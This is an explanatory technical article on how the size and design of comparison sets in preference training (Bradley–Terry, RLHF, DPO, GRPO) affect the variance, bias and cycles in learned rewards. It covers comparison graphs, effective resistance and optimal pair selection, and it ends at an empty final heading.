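# How the size and design of comparison sets change what preference training learns

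## Learning preferences from comparisons

After a language model has learned to predict text and follow instructions, preference training teaches it from verdicts about which of several responses is better. The judge may be a paid labeler, another language model with instructions on how to judge, or a reward model (a network trained on earlier verdicts to give each response a score). Developers collect comparisons mainly because people find them easy to give. In their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct response that a labeler could write down, whereas most people can read two drafts and pick one.

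Suppose someone types "How do I get red wine out of a wool carpet?" and the model produces eight responses, A to H. A gives correct advice in three sentences, B stretches the same advice over a page of bullet points, C asks how old the stain is before answering, and H recommends bleach, which destroys wool. Eight responses make 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 possible pairs. A developer could pay for judgments on all 28, on only the seven pairs that include A, or on only the pairs that look close. The developer could also have a judge rank all eight responses at once. The eight responses are the comparison set, and each way of collecting judgments is a comparison design. Which of the 28 pairs should a judge see, and how might a different choice change what the trained model prefers?

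A comparison set with few comparisons leaves the learned preferences noisy. Some designs also bias those preferences in a consistent direction, and collecting more verdicts under the same design doesn't correct this. Judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and only some designs reveal such cycles.

Statistical methods for learning from comparisons are much older than language models. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a method for measuring attitudes and sensations from paired comparisons in 1927, and two years later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out how to rate chess players from their results. The standard model is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who described it in 1952. Tournament organisers have also long had to decide which comparisons to make. With eight players, a round robin takes 28 games because every pair plays. Three rounds of a Swiss tournament,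 which pairs players with similar running scores, take 12. A knockout takes only seven, but one bad game can eliminate a good player.

### From verdicts to scores

Under the Bradley–Terry model every response has a single score $r$, and the chance that a judge picks A over B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

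If A and B have equal scores, each wins half the time. If A scores one point higher, it wins 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score of 3.2 has meaning only relative to the other scores.

The gap is also the logarithm of the odds, so odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at 3 to 2 and B beats C at 3 to 2, the model sets the odds of A beating C at 9 to 4, whether or not anyone compared A with C. This constraint causes most of the model's problems, but it also greatly reduces the number of values to estimate. Eight responses have 28 pairwise win probabilities, which Bradley–Terry derives from seven free numbers (eight scores, less the arbitrary constant).

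*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied the model to reinforcement learning. People watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better clip in each pair. The researchers fitted a reward function to these choices, which they likened to Elo ratings in chess. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the comparison is obvious.

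With language models the usual procedure is to take an existing model, swap its output layer for one that produces a single number, and adjust the whole network to make the observed verdicts likely. For a prompt $x$ with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

averaged over the dataset. If the network already puts the winner two points ahead, the loss is 0.13; if it has the two responses the wrong way round by the same margin, the loss is 2.13. When the scores are linear in some fixed features of the text, Liu and colleagues note, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. Choosing which pairs to label then becomes a problem in experimental design, a field with a large toolbox.

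*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the judge's true win probabilities and the fitted ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the true preferences obey Bradley–Terry and the network can express the scores, then with enough data the fit is right on every pair the judge compared, whatever the weights. If the preferences don't obey Bradley–Terry, the fit can't match every pair, and the weights determine which pairs it fits less accurately.

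### From scores to a trained model

In the classic two-stage method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer next trains the language model, now called the policy $\pi$, to earn a high score without straying far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. The penalty is there because the reward model is only trustworthy on responses like those it learned from. The objective has an exact solution:

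$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Dividing by a small $\beta$ makes the trained policy much more sensitive to differences in reward. Suppose the reference model produces A and B equally often and A's reward is one point higher. The trained policy produces A 2.7 times as often as B at $\beta=1$, and about 22,000 times as often at $\beta=0.1$. It is also more sensitive to errors in the reward gap. At $\beta=0.1$, an error of 0.2 changes the odds by a factor of about seven.

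Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, starts by solving the equation above for the score, which gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and the policy's own probabilities can stand in for the scores:

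$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Each training step pushes the winner's probability up relative to the loser's, and pushes hardest on the pairs that the policy's implied scores rank in the wrong order. The loss depends only on the ratio of these probabilities, measured against the reference model. As Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, both responses may lose probability while the ratio shifts toward the winner, and the winner may still end up less likely than the loser.

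The standard DPO procedure samples both responses in each comparison from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, developers would rather reuse public preference datasets. Someone else designed the comparisons in those datasets, perhaps for another purpose and with responses from other models.

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues questioned whether scores for single responses can replace preferences between pairs. They proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that drops the Bradley–Terry assumption and works with win probabilities directly. In the version given in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), the policy maximises its average win probability against a fixed mix of opponents $\mu$, minus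 the usual KL penalty, so the choice of opponents is part of the objective.

The other main route keeps the scores and changes how training uses them. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has the current policy sample $G$ responses to each prompt. A reward model scores each one, and the response's advantage, which says how strongly training should raise or lower its probability, is

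$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose the eight carpet responses, in order from A to H, earn 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1 and −3. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so A gets an advantage of 1.41, D gets 0, and H, the bleach answer, gets −2.12. Every word of a response receives the same advantage. GRPO also limits how far the policy can move in one update and puts a KL penalty directly in the loss. *OR Else* (2026) lists small differences between implementations. Some divide by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation, which would give A 1.32 here. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero when all the rewards are equal, in which case every advantage is zero.

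This procedure is a comparison method, even though nobody compares any two responses. A response's reward minus the group mean equals the average of its margins over every member of the group, so all 28 pairs enter at once. *DeepSeekMath* notes that group-relative scoring suits reward models because they are themselves trained on comparisons. A response's advantage therefore depends on which other responses are in the group. If the bleach answer is removed, the mean reward of the remaining seven rises to 0.43. D, an adequate response, keeps the same reward, but its advantage falls from 0 to −0.47, so training now makes it less likely.

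### Two kinds of size

"Size" can refer to two largely unrelated quantities. The group size $G$ is the number of responses the policy samples for one prompt during training. The set size $K$ is the number of responses a judge sees and ranks together. *DeepSeekMath* used $G=64$, but its reward model scored each response separately. If a developer samples eight responses and shows them to a labeler two at a time, the pool contains eight responses, but $K=2$.

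*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, is the best-known case of a larger $K$. Labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is six pairs for four responses, 36 for nine, and 28 for the eight in the carpet example. All 28 pairs in that example come from one person's look at one prompt, so they are not independent evidence. When the researchers shuffled such pairs into the dataset as if they were separate, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses.

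A larger $G$ takes more computation, while a larger $K$ takes more of the judge's attention. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than older methods, because a response's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other responses to the same prompt.

### Variance, bias and cycles

Variance is the error that comes from having limited data. Suppose judges in general would choose A over B 60% of the time. A single verdict then points the wrong way 40% of the time. With ten independent verdicts, B still wins the majority about 17% of the time, and the count is tied another 20%. With a thousand, the chance of either outcome is negligible.

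Real judges are about this noisy, or somewhat less so. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. If every pair were equally hard and the labelers interchangeable, each labeler would choose the favoured response about 84% of the time. In practice, some pairs are surely near coin flips and others near certain, and a comparison set can be designed to include more of either kind.

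Bias is the error that remains with unlimited data. Suppose judges choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60%, and A over C 90%. These choices consistently rank A first, B second and C third, but no set of scores fits all three percentages. Scores that fit the first two give A odds of 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4 over C, which is 69% rather than 90%. A developer who labels only A–B and B–C will therefore get 69% for A over C, however many labels they collect. A developer who labels all three pairs equally often will get a compromise of 68% for each neighbouring pair and 82% for A over C.

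This difference leads to different policies, even though the judge is the same in both cases. With $\beta=0.5$ and a reference model that produces A and C equally often, the policy favours A over C by 5 to 1 under the first design and by about 21 to 1 under the second.

Wills and colleagues distinguish this bias, which comes from giving each response a single score, from the bias that arises when the network is too small or too restricted to express the best available scores. A larger network fixes only the second kind.

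A cycle is the extreme case. Three labelers each have a perfectly consistent ranking: the first puts A over B over C, the second B over C over A, and the third C over A over B. Pool their verdicts and A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and C beats A two times in three. No response deserves the top score. Wills and colleagues state the obstacle as a sum: round any triangle of responses, score gaps must add up to zero, whereas here the log-odds add up to about 2.1. (The 60–60–90 judge fails the same test without any cycle, so the test catches more than circles.)

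If the developer labels all three pairs equally often, Bradley–Terry gives A, B and C the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. Those predictions are wrong, but they don't favor any of the three. If the developer labels only A–B and B–C, the labels look like clear evidence for the order A, B, C, and the fitted model predicts that A beats C 80% of the time. These labelers would actually prefer A to C 33% of the time, but the developer can't detect the error from the labels because nobody compared A with C.

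## How the pattern of comparisons limits estimation

If no judge compares A with C, the fitted gap between their scores depends entirely on verdicts about other pairs. A comparison graph shows how these pairs connect. It has a point for each response and a line between any two responses that a judge has compared, labeled with the number of judgments. If judges compare all 28 pairs of the carpet responses, every point has a line to every other point, and the graph is complete. If they compare only the seven pairs that include A, the lines form a star. If they compare only A–B, B–C and so on up to G–H, the lines form a chain. For now, we assume that the judges' preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly, so any error comes from having too few judgments or comparing the wrong pairs.

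### Unconnected parts and one-sided results

Suppose one team has judges compare A, B, C and D with each other, and another team does the same for E, F, G and H. Nobody compares a response from one group with a response from the other. Adding 5 to every score in the first group changes no win probability within either group, so the verdicts fit just as well if A–D are all far better than E–H or all far worse. As Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, point out, no amount of data collected this way settles the order of two items from different groups. (The MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of scores that makes the observed verdicts most probable.)

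Software often prints scores anyway. A common fix is to add a small penalty on the square of each score, which guarantees a unique solution. But if the graph has two unconnected parts, the penalty centres each part on zero. Both parts then get the same average score, even if every response in one is as bad as the bleach response.

Even a connected comparison graph doesn't guarantee finite scores. Suppose response H loses all seven of its comparisons. Lowering H's score always makes those losses more probable, so the best-fitting score is minus infinity. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the exact condition to L. R. Ford, who proved in 1957 that a unique, finite fit exists only if, however the responses are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every response to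 every other.

Small designs often break Ford's condition. With eight equally good responses and one judgment on each of the 28 pairs, the fit has no finite solution about 12% of the time, usually because some response wins or loses every comparison. The failure rate rises to 61% if the 28 judgments are arranged in a star or a chain, with four on each of seven compared pairs. Each of these pairs is the only link between the responses on its two sides, so a finite fit needs wins in both directions on every pair. Four judgments between equally good responses all agree one time in eight, so all seven pairs have mixed results only (7/8)⁷ = 39% of the time, and otherwise at least one estimated gap is infinite.

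### How well a design ties responses together

The standard summary of a comparison graph is a table of numbers called the graph Laplacian, $L$. Its diagonal entry for each response is the number of judgments that response took part in, and its entry for each pair is minus the number of judgments on that pair, $m_{ij}$. For any list of numbers $v$, one per response,

$$v^{\top}Lv=\sum_{i<j}m_{ij}\,(v_i-v_j)^2 .$$

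Think of $v$ as the error in a set of fitted scores. The sum is large if the error distorts gaps that judges tested many times, and small if it mostly distorts gaps that they rarely or never tested. The second-smallest eigenvalue of $L$, written $\lambda_2$, is the lowest value the sum can take when the errors average zero and their squares add up to one. It therefore measures how firmly the judgments rule out the error that they constrain least. If the graph has two unconnected parts, $\lambda_2$ is zero, because raising one whole part changes no tested gap. (The smallest eigenvalue is always zero, because only gaps between scores count.)

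To find the uncertainty for one particular pair, it helps to treat the graph as an electrical circuit. Replace each judgment with a one-ohm resistor between the two responses. The effective resistance $R_{ij}$ is what a meter would read between responses $i$ and $j$. Resistors end to end add up, and several routes side by side lower the resistance. With many judgments, the variance of a fitted score gap equals this resistance, once each judgment's ability to carry current has been multiplied by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that one of the two responses wins. For equally good responses $p(1-p)$ is 1/4, so

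$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r_i-\hat r_j)\approx 4R_{ij}.$$

Go back to the eight equally good responses and 28 judgments.

In a complete design, each pair gets one judgment. One 1-ohm resistor connects A and B directly, and six 2-ohm routes connect them through one other response each. By symmetry, the six other responses are at the same voltage, so no current flows between them and the resistors joining them can be ignored. Conductance is one divided by resistance, and the conductances of parallel routes add, so the total is 1 + 6 × ½ = 4. The effective resistance is therefore 1/4, and the variance is 1.

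In a star, each of the seven lines gets four judgments, which act like four resistors in parallel and give the line a resistance of 1/4. The path between two outer responses crosses two lines, so its resistance is 1/2 and the variance is 2. In a chain, each line also has a resistance of 1/4, but the path from A to H crosses all seven, so its resistance is 7/4 and the variance is 7.

| Design | Pairs judged | $\lambda_2$ | Lowest variance | Highest variance | Average over all 28 pairs |
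|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 28 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Star | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Chain | 7 | 0.61 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

These figures are rough because, with only 28 judgments, the fit often has no finite solution. The ratios are more useful. Ten times as many judgments would cut every variance to a tenth, and a chain would need 196 judgments to estimate its end-to-end gap as precisely as a complete design does with 28. A variance of 7 is a standard error of 2.6. At $\beta=1$, an error of that size would lead the trained policy to favour one of two equally good responses by about 14 to 1, compared with 2.7 to 1 for an error of 1.

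Spreading judgments over more pairs doesn't always help. Suppose judges compare every pair within A–D and every pair within E–H, plus D with E, and give two judgments on each. That makes 26 judgments over 13 pairs, but only the D–E comparison connects the two groups. The variance of the estimated difference between A and H is 4, twice the highest variance for any pair in the star. The star has weaknesses too. For example, it contains no triangles, so its judgments can't reveal a cycle. An elimination bracket, like the star and the chain, has only one route between any two players.

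The complete design does well because Bradley–Terry pools evidence. The single direct judgment between A and B would give a variance of 4 on its own, and the six indirect routes reduce it to 1. A model that learns a separate win probability for each pair can't use these indirect routes. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) illustrates this with a toy example in which true scores exist. On the same labelling budget, the unrestricted model has a larger upper bound on its errors, and training can exploit those errors. This comparison between the models assumes that Bradley–Terry is correct. With judges like the 60–60–90 ones, pooling reduces noise but introduces bias.

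### What happens with many responses

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out how the error grows with the number of responses $d$ and the number of judgments $n$. They studied the minimax error, which is the smallest error that any method of estimation can guarantee whatever the true scores are. For Bradley–Terry and similar models, the expected total squared error satisfies

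$$c_1\,\frac{d^2}{n}\;\le\;\text{minimax error}\;\le\;c_2\,\frac{d}{\lambda_2(L)} .$$

The result assumes independent verdicts, a connected graph that the developer fixes before seeing results, enough judgments, and true scores between $-B$ and $B$ for some known $B$. The constants depend on $B$. Without a limit on the scores, the worst-case error is infinite, because a finite set of verdicts can't distinguish a win probability of 99.9% from one of 99.9999%.

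For good designs, the two sides of the formula have the same order. Each judgment adds 1 to two diagonal entries of $L$, so the eigenvalues sum to $2n$. One eigenvalue is zero, and $\lambda_2$ is the smallest of the rest, so it can't exceed their average, $2n/(d-1)$. A complete design reaches this ceiling and has a total error of order $d^2/n$, or $d/n$ per response. To keep the error per response fixed, the number of judgments therefore needs to grow in proportion to the number of responses, not the much larger number of pairs. A star achieves the same order of error, as does an expander, a graph in which each response is compared with only a fixed number of others but removing a few lines can't separate the graph into two large parts.

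For a chain, Shah and colleagues showed only that the error lies between order $d^3/n$ and order $d^4/n$, where $d$ is the number of responses and $n$ is the number of judgments. They conjectured that the error follows the average effective resistance over all pairs, which would make it $d^3/n$. Bong and Rinaldo report that an estimator by Hendrickx and colleagues achieves this lower rate. At that rate, doubling the number of responses while keeping the number of judgments fixed multiplies the total error in a chain by about eight, compared with about four in a complete design.

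Rates of this kind are enough to rule out a chain, but not to choose between a complete design and a star, because they omit constant factors and so hide a twofold difference. Shah and colleagues also tested five designs in three experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The 140 workers in each experiment compared either circle areas, ages or distances between cities. The complete design gave the best estimates and the chain the worst, which broadly agrees with the theory. The researchers warn, however, that real answers may not follow the model, so the designs may not rank as predicted.

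Later work has mostly relaxed the assumptions. Bong and Rinaldo remove the need for a known limit $B$ by weighting each line in the graph by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that one response is preferred to the other. A judgment on an evenly matched pair has a weight of 0.25, and one on a 90–10 pair has a weight of 0.09. If $\lambda_2$ of the weighted graph is at least $2\log d$, where $d$ is the number of responses, Ford's condition fails with probability at most $2/\sqrt d$. This bound is nearly useless for eight responses, where it is 71%, but it falls to 2% for 10,000.

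In October 2026 Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, gave a bound that holds for every pair at once:

$$\big|(\hat r_i-\hat r_j)-(r_i-r_j)\big|\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{R_{ij}\log d}+\frac{(\log d)^2}{\lambda_2(L)} .$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant that depends on the range of the true scores. The result requires that range to stay bounded and $\lambda_2$ to grow faster than $(\log d)^2$. Unlike several earlier results, it allows some responses to appear in far more comparisons than others. The first term is the ordinary noise from the circuit calculation. If the graph is well connected and no pair gets more than one judgment, $R_{ij}$ is close to $1/n_i + 1/n_j$, where $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of comparisons involving $i$ and $j$, so a developer can estimate the noise by counting comparisons.

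The second term covers an error that the circuit leaves out. Han and colleagues illustrate it with two central items that judges compare with each of 2,046 others but never with each other. With 50 judgments per pair, the fitted gap between the two has a standard error of 0.009 but is too wide by 0.015 on average. This excess shrinks with more judgments per pair and is far too small to change a trained policy much, but it matters more when reporting confidence intervals.

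Indirect evidence can work very well when the model is right. Han and colleagues took the network of 124,005 men's professional tennis matches from 1980 to 2024 and simulated new results on it from known scores. Across nine pairs of players, four of which had never met, the 95% intervals for the gap in scores contained the true value 93.6% to 96.4% of the time. Because the results were simulated from the Bradley–Terry model, this tests the graph theory but not whether the model describes tennis.

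### Comparing or scoring directly

Asking people to score each response out of 100 would avoid the graph problem, because all the scores would be on a common scale, but people may not score as accurately as they compare. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven tasks on Mechanical Turk with 100 people each. They randomly assigned people to give numbers or to compare, then converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, so that the two methods could be judged on the same measure.

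In the original figures, comparing items gave fewer errors than scoring them in all seven tasks. The revised figures in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* are less one-sided. People who compared circle areas were wrong 6% of the time, against 17% for people who gave numbers. For piano notes, the figures were 20% and 29%. For distances between cities, the gap shrank from 29 percentage points in the original to three in the revision. For advertising taglines, where "error" means disagreement between people, scoring had a slightly lower error rate. In every task, comparing took 44% to 73% of the time that scoring took, though the comparison version showed the same questions in pairs and may have asked for fewer answers.

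A comparison is less noisy, but it yields only one bit, so the researchers also worked out the error after combining many answers. In both formats the average squared error per item grows in proportion to $d/n$, so the choice between them depends on how noisy a single answer is, not on how many items or answers there are. The theorem's bounds are too wide to show much more than that. For scores within one noise unit of zero, they place the error from comparisons between about 0.00002 and 10,000 times the noise variance times $d/n$.

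Shah and colleagues fitted scores to the answers of five people at a time in three of the tasks. Compared with numerical answers, comparisons halved the squared error for distances, from 0.33 to 0.17, and reduced it for piano notes from 0.51 to 0.44. The two formats were about level for counting spelling mistakes. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks. These were mostly questions with a factual answer, so the same gap may not hold when people judge pages of advice.

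### When responses share a scoring function

Most preference data for language models has too few comparisons per prompt to estimate response scores from each prompt's graph alone. Fang and colleagues count about 160,000 comparisons of 320,000 responses in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of judgments on helpfulness and harmlessness, so each response appears once on average. The typical graph has two points joined by one line, with one judgment on it. Such a graph always fails Ford's condition, and no line connects responses to different prompts.

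Reward models can learn from comparisons that don't link responses to different prompts because one network computes all the scores from the text. A comparison of two answers about carpets therefore also changes the scores of answers about curtains. Fang and colleagues describe the task as learning a function from many disconnected local comparisons, instead of estimating separate scores on one connected graph. The scores of responses to different prompts still have no common zero, but this is harmless as long as training uses only score differences between responses to the same prompt.

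When a reward model scores responses by features they share, the comparisons may not determine each feature's weight. Suppose the model adds one weight if an answer is correct and another if it is short. If every labelled pair sets a short, correct answer against a long, wrong one, the labels determine the sum of the two weights but not how to split it, so the model might learn to reward brevity alone. More prompts of the same kind wouldn't fix this, even if every pair of answers were judged. It would help to add a few pairs that set a long, correct answer against a short, wrong one.

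Pukdee and colleagues generalise $\lambda_2$ to cover this case. Their connectivity degree takes two scoring functions $f$ and $g$ that the network could represent, and asks how far they differ on the pairs in the data compared with how far they differ on the responses that matter later:

$$\lambda_{\text{conn}}=\inf_{f,g}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test}}(f-g)} .$$

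Here $\Delta f$ is the score gap that $f$ gives to a pair, and the variance is computed within each prompt and then averaged across prompts. A value near zero means that two functions can agree on almost every labelled pair and still rank new responses differently. If each response has its own free score, the formula reduces to $\lambda_2$ of the graph divided by the number of judgments. If the score is a weighted sum of features, the formula becomes the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the feature differences. In the example of short, correct answers, that eigenvalue is zero.

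They computed it for four public datasets. For each one, they trained a linear scoring layer on top of a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model, using 10,000 pairs. They tested all four scoring layers on prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions, using labels from a strong reward model.

| Training data | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Average score gap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
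| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP (Stanford Human Preferences, from Reddit) | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity do worst, which fits the theory. But HH-RLHF has nearly four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and slightly lower accuracy, and UltraFeedback has an advantage because it is tested on its own kind of prompt. Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from the effects of their other differences.

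Synthetic data allowed a cleaner test because the researchers knew the true scores. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing the losing responses to raise connectivity improved accuracy only when the true gaps between responses were already large. When the gaps were small, it made little difference, because even modest errors in the estimated scores were enough to put two responses in the wrong order.

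## Choosing which pairs to label on a fixed budget

A developer can generate far more responses than people could judge, then inspect them before choosing which pairs to label. Eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts make 28,000 candidate pairs, and a budget of 1,000 labels covers 3.6% of them. Optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics that plans measurements in advance, gives rules for choosing those pairs.

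### How much a pair can teach

The method first turns each response into a list of $d$ numbers, its features. With a language model these usually come from the last hidden layer, which has 4,096 entries in a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. If the score is a weighted sum of the features, a comparison depends only on the difference $z$ between the two lists. Liu and colleagues give the information in one verdict as

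$$p(1-p)\,zz^{\top},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the first response wins and $zz^{\top}$ is the $d\times d$ table of products of the entries of $z$. The sum of these tables over all labelled pairs is the information matrix $M$. With many labels, its inverse approximates the variances and covariances of the estimated weights. If every response has its own free score, $M$ is just the graph Laplacian with each judgment weighted by $p(1-p)$.

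Go back to the scoring rule with one weight for correctness and one for brevity. Suppose A is correct and short, B correct and long, H wrong and short, and G wrong and long. If every contest were an even match, 28 judgments would give:

| Pairs judged | Information matrix | Determinant | Variance of each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 on A–G | $\begin{pmatrix}7&7\\7&7\end{pmatrix}$ | 0 | infinite |
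| 14 on A–B, 14 on A–H | $\begin{pmatrix}3.5&0\\0&3.5\end{pmatrix}$ | 12.25 | 0.29 |
| 14 on A–G, 14 on B–H | $\begin{pmatrix}7&0\\0&7\end{pmatrix}$ | 49 | 0.14 |

Splitting the labels between A–G and B–H gives half the variance of the one-feature-at-a-time design, because every verdict tests both features. But a judge would nearly always prefer A to G. If the judge prefers A 95% of the time, each verdict carries about a fifth of the information assumed here.

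A developer still needs to reduce the matrix to a single number that can be optimised. D-optimal design maximises the determinant, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights. G-optimal design minimises the largest variance of any predicted score gap. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that, in the standard linear setting, the two criteria have the same solution. There is always an optimal design that uses at most $d(d+1)/2$ distinct pairs, however many are available. The usual solver, the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, repeatedly moves a little of the budget to whichever pair would improve the criterion most.

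Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to language models in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Their method uses feature differences to pick every pair in advance, so labelers can work through them in one batch. It is designed to keep simple regret low. Simple regret is how far the response that the fitted scores would pick falls short of the best available one, measured on the worst prompt. If the true score is linear in known features, and both features and weights are bounded, their upper and lower bounds on this regret match up to constants and logarithmic factors. They point out that comparing two excellent responses with nearly the same features is less informative than comparing either one with a worse but different response.

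### Aiming at the trained policy

D-optimal design treats all the weights as equally important to estimate, even though some errors in them change what the trained model produces and others hardly affect it. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) instead bases the criterion on the policy's performance.

In this set-up, the reference model generates a large pool of responses to each prompt. A design $D$ divides a single labelling budget among the within-prompt pairs of all prompts. The developer samples $n$ pairs in those proportions, collects a preference label for each, and trains a policy $\hat\pi_n$ with DPO. The aim is to bring $J(\hat\pi_n)$ close to the best achievable value, $J(\pi^*)$, where $J$ is the expected reward minus the KL penalty.

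Each pair $e$ has a sensitivity vector $g_e$, which records how much DPO's implied score gap would change if training nudged each of the policy's parameters $\theta$. For a policy that is linear in its features, $g_e$ is $\beta$ times the feature difference. The design affects the result only through one matrix, $\Sigma_D=\mathbb{E}_{e\sim D}[g_eg_e^{\top}]$. With high probability, once $n$ is large enough,

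$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi_n)\;\le\;\frac{C}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I(\theta^*)\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}(\theta^*)\big).$$

$\theta^*$ is the parameter setting of the best policy, and $I$ is the policy's Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly its output probabilities depend on each parameter. The dagger marks an inverse that ignores directions that comparisons can't measure, such as adding a constant to every score. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

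The proof first approximates the loss in $J$ near the optimum as the squared error in the parameters, weighted by $I$. DPO's parameter error has a covariance of order $\Sigma_D^{\dagger}/n$, so the expected weighted error is of order $\operatorname{tr}(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger})/n$. A lower bound then shows that no other estimate of the policy from the same labels can beat this rate on average over a smooth prior on $\theta^*$.

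The bounds match in the trace and the $1/n$ rate, but their constants may differ widely. Because the proof assumes bounded scores, it absorbs the factor $p(1-p)$ into those constants. The criterion therefore doesn't distinguish an evenly matched pair from a lopsided one with the same sensitivity vector.

When each response has its own free score, the trace has a simple form. Up to a constant, it equals

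$$\sum_{i<j}\pi_i\,\pi_j\,R_{ij},$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability that the policy produces response $i$ and $R_{ij}$ is the effective resistance between $i$ and $j$ when the lines carry their shares of the budget. Precision matters most for pairs of responses that the policy is likely to produce. D-optimal design ignores $\pi$ and spreads the labels equally over all 28 pairs of the carpet responses.

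Suppose the reference model produces A 65% of the time and each of the other seven responses 5% of the time. The table compares three designs. A 10% lower value means that 10% fewer labels give the same bound.

| Design | Labels that involve A | Criterion if A stays the favourite | Criterion if B takes A's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally (D-optimal) | 25% | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Draw both responses from the reference model | 89% | 2.09 | 3.14 |
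| Minimise the trace | 48% | 1.71 | 2.19 |

The trace design needs 13% fewer labels than equal spreading. Drawing both responses from the reference model, as standard DPO does, is worse than either because it rarely compares the less common responses with each other.

The main weakness, shown in the last column, is that the best design depends on $\theta^*$, which the developer is collecting labels to find. Han, Goyal and Ma substitute the reference model's parameters, because the KL penalty keeps the trained policy nearby. They prove that the resulting design is worse than the best one by at most a constant factor, which depends on how far the best policy lies from the reference model. But a small difference in true scores can move the policy far from the reference model. At $\beta=0.1$, B takes over A's 65% share if its true score is only about half a point higher than A's and the other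 responses lie midway between. The design tuned to A then needs 12% more labels than equal spreading, which roughly cancels what it would have saved.

The theorem also requires that verdicts follow Bradley–Terry and that some setting of the parameters reproduce the best policy exactly. The candidate responses must differ in every direction the model could learn, the design must cover all those directions, and the DPO loss must have a single best solution. Large networks meet these conditions approximately at best. The trace also leaves out the bias that would arise if verdicts didn't follow Bradley–Terry.

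### What the experiments compared

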